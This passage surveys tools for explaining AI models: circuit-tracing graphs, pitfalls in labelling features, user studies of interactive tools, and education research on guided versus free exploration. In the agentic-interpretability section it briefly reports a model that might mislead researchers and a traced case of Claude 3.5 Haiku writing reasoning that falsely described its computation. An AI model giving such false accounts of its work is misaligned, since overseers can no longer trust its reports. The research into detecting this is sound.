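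Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is the output of the neurons in one layer, ŷ is the imitation of it, and the sum runs over all the layers. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps nearly all the features at zero (on average, about 235 are active on each token). This makes each feature more likely to respond to a single recognisable thing.

For a given prompt, a program then calculates how strongly each active feature pushes the others up or down:

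effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up, much like the contributions in an additive model, and the feature becomes active if the total passes its threshold. With invented numbers, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might receive these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Say a capital" features | 3 | 1 | 3 |
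| Unexplained | – | – | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

If the threshold is 3, the "Austin" feature is active. Researchers can test this calculation by pushing the "Texas" features from 4 to −4, which should lower the total to 2 and switch the "Austin" feature off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the program keeps only the parts of the graph that matter most for the output. The reduced graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The user then opens a feature to see passages of text that activate it and words it makes the model more likely to produce, and labels it. They also follow its connections forwards and backwards, and group features with similar roles. For the Dallas prompt, the groups included "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

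The finished diagram suggested that the model used both methods. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". Another went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The features belong to an imitation of the model, so after settling on the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by pushing its features to negative values. In a further test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by running a version of the prompt about Oakland.

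| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave answers that weren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

This is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to choose the capital. But the tests are less detailed than the graph, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once. They also tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Suppressing features by pushing them below zero puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach, since features never go negative on their own. In a broader check on individual features, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another correlated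 at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. The estimates were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

Other people can now do the same with models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software called *circuit-tracer* for producing the graphs, and an interface for exploring them on Neuronpedia, a website for looking inside AI models. Users of *circuit-tracer* can also set features to any value and see how the output changes.

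### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and they were experienced users of an interface they describe as fairly complex and slow to learn. Their published examples are successes, so a reader who browses them will overestimate how often the method works.

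One reason for the failures is that the imitation is imperfect. Its reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%. The graph includes this gap as "error nodes", like the unexplained input in the table above, and users can't trace them back any further. When the model refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

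Pruning removes more, and Ameisen and colleagues give the figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the most important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The graphs also don't explain attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens to take information from. The model was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks text after the letter B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a version that also traces attention.

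The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the answer depends on those features being suppressed. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show that the model always finds capitals in two steps.

### Labels that other data overturn

People label features by reading examples, and the examples can suggest the wrong meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this with an earlier language model. They looked up the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons, number 221, in several collections of text:

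| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had browsed only the first collection would have had good reason to label the neuron "meanings of songs".

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets whose sentences strongly activated a neuron. But they also found one in 27 of the 33 sets whose sentences scored highest on a random mixture of neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. There is no particular reason for a random mixture to represent anything, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence of what the neuron does.

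Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity in BERT, so the ten sentences that most strongly activate almost any mixture of neurons will resemble one another. Different collections of sentences occupy different regions of this arrangement, so each collection produces its own pattern.

Learned features should be less prone to this problem than raw neurons, and Anthropic's interface shows examples that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly. Yet Ameisen and colleagues misinterpreted many features for addition. They could check these features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it detected only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It would respond to 36 + 59 but not to 27 + 48, although both sums end in 5. They expect labels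 to be less accurate for vaguer subjects, where they can't check every case.

Even a label that fits the examples can mean several things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a sentiment feature, which might reveal the sentiment of a text, change the sentiment of the model's writing when someone adjusts the feature, or play a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment. Each possibility needs a different test. Labels may also fail on new kinds of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of features, and notes that most tests of labels use only one language.

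Users can catch some errors by trying their own examples. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching Neuronpedia's features by concept. In one demonstration, a user looking for superheroes tested a promising feature and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules, so "heroes" would have been the wrong label.

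In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to work out what two features of an image model responded to, then predict how strongly each would respond to other pictures. They spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features. At that pace, checking all 55 nodes in the default acronym graph this carefully would take more than 11 hours, though practised researchers are surely faster.

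Language models now do some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) uses one language model to describe groups of features in another, including for questions about state capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping as well, but its method ignores where in the prompt each feature is active and how the features affect one another. Automatic labels save users a lot of reading, but users who skip the examples lose the chance to notice that they don't fit the label.

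### Letting the model do the teaching

A language model might also be able to teach people about itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which the model does this over a long conversation, keeping track of what the user knows and raising points the user hasn't asked about. The chat systems that answer questions about loan or diabetes models mostly wait for a question and look up the answer. The proposal is closer to what Miller wanted, an explaining system that takes account of what the user believes.

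Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with imagined examples. In one, a chess model infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles to teach a concept slightly beyond the player's current level. In another, researchers alter parts of a model while asking it to explain the effects, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

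They acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they consider direct inspection a better fit for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be trying to mislead people. The explanations are also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies shape the one they get. They suggest using language models in place of users in some tests, while still measuring practical results with people, such as whether they debug a model faster. The model could also write a summary at the end of the conversation for others to check.

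Even a cooperative model can describe its own reasoning incorrectly. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, so its written reasoning was a false account of what it had done. Comparing a model's explanations with its internal activity could expose such errors, but only for prompts where that activity is readable.

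### Evidence about users

The "Sacramento" result is evidence about the network, not about whether people who explore the graph understand the model better than people who read a page about it. No published experiment appears to have compared the two groups. Lindsey and colleagues report that the raw graphs were of little use to them without an interactive interface, but they were describing their own research.

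Such an experiment could ask participants about interventions. After studying the Dallas graph, they could predict what the model would answer if researchers suppressed "capital" or swapped in another state. Researchers could then check the predictions by running the model with those changes.

The existing user studies are of related tools. Li and colleagues asked 12 people who already knew about learned features to use ConceptViz to find one for "negative emotions" and then explore a topic of their own. Their average ratings of the tool were between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. These ratings are opinions, so they can't support the abstract's claim that ConceptViz helps researchers form more accurate mental models.

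*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with a knowledge test. PatchLens displays a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the model's activity at that point. Users can drag a cell from one prompt to another and run the model again. For example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but dragging in one cell from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

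The 61 participants had no formal background in AI. About half used PatchLens, and the rest used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model is built. In an earlier study that Lincroft and colleagues cite, users of Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used static blog posts or videos.

| | PatchLens (32) | Transformer Explainer (29) |
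|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |

The difference in correct answers was not significant. The results are consistent with anything from 2.8 more correct answers with Transformer Explainer to 0.3 more with PatchLens. A quarter of the difference came from one question about the model's "weights", a word that the PatchLens tutorial didn't use.

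Nobody took the test beforehand and every group had a tool, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from either tool. It also doesn't compare exploring with reading, because both tools were interactive. The questions were about how language models produce text in general, such as whether a model's confidence means its answer is correct. Someone could have become good at predicting what dragging a cell would do without scoring any higher on the test.

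Looking inside a model may make some people less sure that they can explain how it works. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used a similar technique by running code. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting with their own prompts, but they struggled to tell whether it was true more generally. Some became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text, and these were the students who had been most confident at the start. One said, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". Lincroft and colleagues think these students were correcting an earlier overestimate, because they were making competent observations while their confidence fell.

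In the main experiment, the tools differed most clearly in how people explored them. Both accepted any prompt, but almost nobody wrote a new one for Transformer Explainer. Many of the people who wrote their own prompts in PatchLens followed a pattern from its tutorial. For example, one tutorial prompt claimed that the user had already mentioned a favourite colour, then left the colour for the model to fill in. The point was that the model can't see past conversations, and one participant rewrote the prompt to ask about a favourite pet.

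## Free and guided exploration compared

People who borrowed prompts from the PatchLens tutorial were exploring with some help. Education researchers have studied how much help learners need when exploring since the 1950s. The belief that people understand a model better by exploring it rests largely on this research, and in most of the experiments, exploring with help worked better than exploring alone.

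### Discovery learning

In discovery learning, the teacher holds back a rule or idea and learners have to find it themselves with the materials they have. The psychologist Jerome Bruner made an influential case for it in 1961. One reason to expect it to work is the "generation effect", in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves. But Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) point out in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* that most experiments on this effect used simple tasks, such as recalling a word.

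Cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect that people will have trouble learning from free exploration. People can hold only a few things in working memory at once, and someone exploring a model has to choose what to try, keep track of the results and work out what they mean, which may leave little capacity for learning. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argue against minimal guidance on these grounds, and define learning as a change in long-term memory. By that definition, a loan applicant could move the sliders until the model approved the loan and still learn nothing, if they couldn't say afterwards what had changed the decision.

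*Should There Be a Three-Strikes Rule Against Pure Discovery Learning?* (Mayer, 2004) reviews three bodies of research. It distinguishes pure discovery, in which learners get little or no guidance, from guided discovery, in which a teacher adds hints, direction or feedback. The oldest experiments used puzzles such as finding the odd word out in "cycle, seldom, sawdust, sausage, cellar". The answer is "cycle", because its first syllable sounds different from the others. In a 1957 experiment by Kittel, some students got no hints, some got a hint about the rule, and others got both the rule and the answer. Students without hints did worst at remembering the rules and solving new problems, and those with only a hint did best.

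The second group of studies concerned conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of dolls doesn't change how many there are. This is the weakest part of the review, because few of the studies compared free discovery with teaching. The third group concerned Logo, a programming language that its champion Seymour Papert thought children could learn without being taught. Children with more than 50 hours of free practice could write short programs but had many wrong ideas about how programs work. In a later experiment, students who got hints, feedback and examples of good design wrote better programs than students who did the same projects with only a manual.

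Mayer's explanation is that people who explore freely may never come across what they are supposed to learn. For example, someone who tries only $3,411 and $20,000 in the What-If Tool would miss the surprising prediction at $0. Mayer also argues that learning depends on what people think about, and that physical activity helps only if it prompts the right thinking. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, control over the settings led people to explore more but not to learn more, which fits this view.

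Alfieri and colleagues quantified the comparison in two meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Negative numbers in the table mean the discovery group did worse.

| Comparison | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Unassisted discovery against explicit instruction (108 studies) | −0.38 |
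| – adults only | −0.26 |
| – against worked examples | −0.63 |
| – against explanations provided to the learner | −0.28 |
| – unpublished studies only | −0.01 |
| Assisted discovery against other instruction (56 studies) | +0.30 |
| – unpublished studies only | −0.54 |

An effect of 0.38 is fairly small. A randomly chosen learner who got explicit instruction would outscore a randomly chosen unassisted one about 61% of the time. With the effect of 0.30 for assisted discovery, a learner who got assisted discovery would outscore one who got other instruction about 58% of the time. That other instruction included unassisted discovery, so the figure doesn't show that guided exploration beats a good lesson by that much.

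The unpublished studies are a reason for caution, because they show no disadvantage for free discovery but a clear disadvantage for assisted discovery. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that 960 missing studies would be needed to make the benefit of assistance statistically insignificant. But such calculations usually assume that the missing studies would average no effect, and the unpublished studies Alfieri and colleagues found averaged a negative effect for assistance.

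Alfieri and colleagues report a significant disadvantage for some kinds of unassisted discovery, but not for computer simulations, the kind closest to a what-if tool. This is weak evidence that simulations are an exception, because the kinds did not differ reliably from one another.

### Changing one thing at a time

Scientists learn to change one factor in an experiment and keep the others the same, so they know what caused any difference in the result. Psychologists call this the control-of-variables strategy. Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, compared two ways for children to learn it.

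The 112 participants, mostly aged nine or ten, rolled balls down two ramps to find out what affected how far the balls went. The children could change the steepness, length and surface of each ramp, and choose a rubber ball or a golf ball. If one ramp is steep and smooth with a golf ball, and the other is shallow and rough with a rubber ball, a child can't tell from the result which difference mattered.

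All the children first designed four experiments themselves. Half then watched an adult set up good and bad experiments, said whether each would let them "tell for sure", and heard why it would or wouldn't. The other half kept designing experiments, with no teaching or feedback. Afterwards, everyone designed four more. Klahr and Nigam counted children as masters if at least three of these were sound. (The table leaves out eight children who got all four right at the start.)

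| | Taught (52) | Discovery (52) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound experiments before (of 4) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sound experiments after (of 4) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Became masters | 77% | 23% |
| Valid criticisms of two posters, masters | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Valid criticisms of two posters, others | 8.2 | 9.1 |

The last two rows come from a test about a week later, in which the children criticised other pupils' science posters. Klahr and Nigam found no significant difference between children who had mastered the strategy through discovery and those who had mastered it through instruction. They concluded that how the children had learned the strategy didn't matter, whereas advocates of discovery had argued that people can apply knowledge more widely if they found it themselves. But only 12 children had mastered the strategy through discovery, and the results are consistent with those children making anywhere from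 about two fewer criticisms to four more than the other group. They may also have been the most able children to begin with.

Kuhn and Dean (2005) object that one short session is not enough for discovery to work. They cite studies in which children developed these skills through repeated practice, without direct instruction. They concede that this takes much more time, but argue that it also teaches children something about the strategy itself. A method that needs weeks of practice is of little use to someone trying to understand why they were refused a loan.

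The children were taught how to explore, but they still had to find out for themselves what made balls roll further. Alfieri and colleagues report that Klahr taught the strategy because the materials don't show when a test is badly designed. A what-if tool has the same limitation. If a user changes four inputs at once, the tool returns a correct prediction for the new case but doesn't warn that the comparison is uninformative.

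Adults may not need this lesson, though. Participants in the studies by Chromik and Panigrahi mostly changed one value at a time anyway, and those in Chromik's study had more trouble with the next step, recognising a general pattern.

The strategy can also mislead people when inputs interact. The second bank, for example, requires an income of at least 40,000 euros and savings of at least 10,000. An applicant whose income is too low could test savings correctly and still conclude that they don't matter. It would be better to teach this applicant to repeat the test from a different starting point. Someone who started with an approved applicant who had an income of 50,000 and savings of 20,000 could lower each input separately and discover both requirements in two tries. If the bank instead accepted anyone who met either requirement, it would be better to start with a refused applicant who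 met neither. An interface could suggest trying both kinds of applicant without using any information about the model.

### Animated algorithms and explorable tools

Computer science teachers have long used animations to show how an algorithm works, for example how a program sorts a list. *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) analysed 24 experiments on whether these animations help. More than 40% found no significant benefit. The main finding was that what students did with an animation affected their learning more than what it showed them.

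*Algorithm Visualization* (Shaffer, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) describes some of the studies behind this conclusion. In one, students who created their own visualisations did better on tests than those who only watched. The watchers did slightly worse than students who had only heard the lecture. In another, students who made visualisations from art supplies learned as much as those who made them on a computer.

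Saraiya (2002), in *Effective Features of Algorithm Visualizations*, studied individual features. According to Shaffer and colleagues, letting students control the pace helped most, and a well-chosen set of example data also showed promise. Adding a written outline of the program increased the time students spent but not their understanding. Neither of the helpful features gives students much freedom. Students who press "next" to step through an example chosen for them explore very little, but they have time to think about a good example.

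*Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?* (2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, compared interactive and static versions of the same machine-learning lessons. The participants were computer science students who had not taken a machine-learning course. One lesson covered principal component analysis, which summarises data by finding the directions in which they vary most. The other covered gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error.

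Students learned more about principal component analysis from the interactive version, but it made no difference to how much they learned about gradient descent or to their motivation in either lesson. This may be because gradient descent is easy to show in a series of still pictures, like steps down a hill, while principal component analysis finds the best direction through a cloud of points, which is easier to see by turning a line through them. That is a guess from only two topics, but the result does suggest that designers can't assume interaction will help with one topic because it helped with another.

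In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare their tool with a blog post and a video. The tool runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in a web browser. Users can type their own text, open up parts of the model to see the calculations, and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The 90 participants knew little about generative AI. Each had up to 45 minutes with one of the three resources, which the researchers had trimmed to cover the same material, and then took a seven-question quiz without it.

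People who used the tool got 73.3% of the questions right, significantly more than those who read the blog or watched the video (p = 0.021 for each comparison). These tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The tool's clearest advantage over the blog was on the question about temperature and similar settings, which its users could adjust themselves. People who watched the video scored lower than the tool's users but rated their own understanding about as highly.

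The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 participants, partly for failing simple questions about the resource they had used, such as the range of the temperature slider. People who struggled with the tool may have been more likely to fail these questions, which would have left a stronger group.

The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from exploring, because everyone who used the tool had a card that explains the model in steps, highlights the relevant part of the screen and gives instructions on what to click or adjust. Cho and colleagues added the card after an earlier test with 145 people, in which 74% preferred the tool to a blog post but some found it hard to get started. In the experiment by Lincroft and colleagues, almost nobody wrote a new prompt for Transformer Explainer, so the tool may work mostly as a well-illustrated lesson.

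### Exploring without a lesson plan

The research on teaching applies less directly to someone exploring a bank's model. A teacher knows the rule that students should find, gives hints towards it, and tests whether they found it. An applicant the bank has refused has no set rule to look for and may not know what to ask, like many people in the pilot study of the planning software.

With a glass-box model, the designer can read the rules and point users towards an important one, such as the age rule in the made-up tree. A black box may contain a surprising rule that nobody has found, so the designer can't hint at it. The designer can still teach a method, as Klahr and Nigam did, because advice such as "change one input, then repeat the test on a different applicant" doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

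The comparison groups differ as well. Explicit instruction usually covers what students will be tested on, while a static explanation of a model often omits it. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the people who could only browse had 20 random profiles rather than worked examples, so their low scores don't contradict Alfieri and colleagues. The education research suggests that free exploration would do worse against a page that stated the model's main rules and worked through a few cases.

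The closest experiment to that test is by Mindlin and colleagues. In it, people who clicked on prepared questions learned more than people who read a full report. Because the questions had been chosen for them, their exploration was closer to Mayer's guided discovery than to pure discovery.

### Forms of guidance

An explanation interface can guide its users in several ways, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

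| Form | Example with the bank | Evidence from explanation interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before reveal | Guess the new score, then see it | No separate test |
| Suggested tests | "Try this change on an approved applicant" | Prepared questions beat a full report, but nobody compared them with free exploration alone |
| Sensible defaults | Keep age fixed unless the user frees it | Fixed settings did as well as user control |
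| Gradual disclosure | Show the decision first and the contributions on request | Mostly opinions |
| Stating limits | "This chart doesn't rank the inputs" | Higher scores in a large experiment |

Asking for a prediction makes people commit to what they believe. Suppose the first bank's applicant thinks time in the job hardly matters, and predicts that one more year would leave the score at 28. The screen then shows 30. Without the prediction, the applicant might see 30 and not notice that it conflicts with their belief. Several experiments, including the one by Mindlin and colleagues, have asked people to make predictions while learning about a model. But they asked every group, so the results don't show what predicting added.

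Shaffer and colleagues describe a system that asked students questions while they watched an animation of an algorithm. Students who used it spent significantly more time on the material than other students but learned no more. The questions may have been poor, but stopping people to ask them questions isn't enough by itself.

The best evidence on defaults is the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, in which fixed settings made the task less demanding. Those settings happened to suit the task, though, and a poor default could hide an important rule from everyone who didn't change it. Kölmel and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and others, which suggests that people who like being able to adjust an algorithm want some control over it but don't particularly want more. If so, a default with one or two options might satisfy most users.

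Revealing details gradually should reduce the load on working memory, and Transformer Explainer relies on this heavily. But Cho and colleagues tested it only together with the tool's other features, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues only proposed it for a model's weights. It also depends on users opening the details. Fewer than half of the blackjack players who had sliders ever used them, and hidden information would be even easier to ignore.

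### Correcting the model

People have a clearer reason to study an explanation when they can use it to fix something. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built on this idea. In explanatory debugging, the system shows why it made each prediction, and the user corrects it by changing the explanation. The paper cites earlier work in which participants said they would pay attention to explanations only if doing so helped them control the system.

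Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the sizes of the folders with how common each word is in them:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × product of (word's frequency in hockey / its frequency in baseball)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are twice as many hockey messages as baseball messages. A new message contains "Stanley", which is six times as common in hockey, and "tiger", which is three times as common in baseball. The odds of hockey are 2 × 6 ÷ 3 = 4, so its probability is 80%. If the user knows that Stanley is a colleague who writes about baseball, they can tell the system to ignore the word. The odds then fall to 2 ÷ 3, a probability of 40%, and the message moves to the baseball folder.

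EluciDebug shows the words in a cloud, with larger type for words that favour one folder more strongly, above a chart of the folder sizes. Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming people, which is partly why they chose a simple model. They also wanted users to be able to undo any correction and see the effect of even a small one. Both features should make it safer to experiment, and seeing the effects gives people the feedback that free exploration often lacks.

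Participants who used this approach understood the system 52% better than those who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The 52% is a relative gain, so if the traditional group had averaged 10 points, the other group would have averaged about 15.

Users of the traditional system couldn't see which words the classifier relied on. The experiment therefore compared a system that offered both explanations and corrections with one that offered neither, so the explanations alone might account for most of the gain in understanding. Separating their effects would require a third group that could read the explanations but not change them.

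Explanatory debugging helps users who don't know what to ask. When a model puts a message in the wrong folder, the user can ask why, then check the answer by moving the message to the right one. An applicant who is refused a loan can't correct the bank's model, and may not know whether the refusal was a mistake. A loan officer who has seen which customers repaid is in a better position, because they can start with the predictions that turned out to be wrong.
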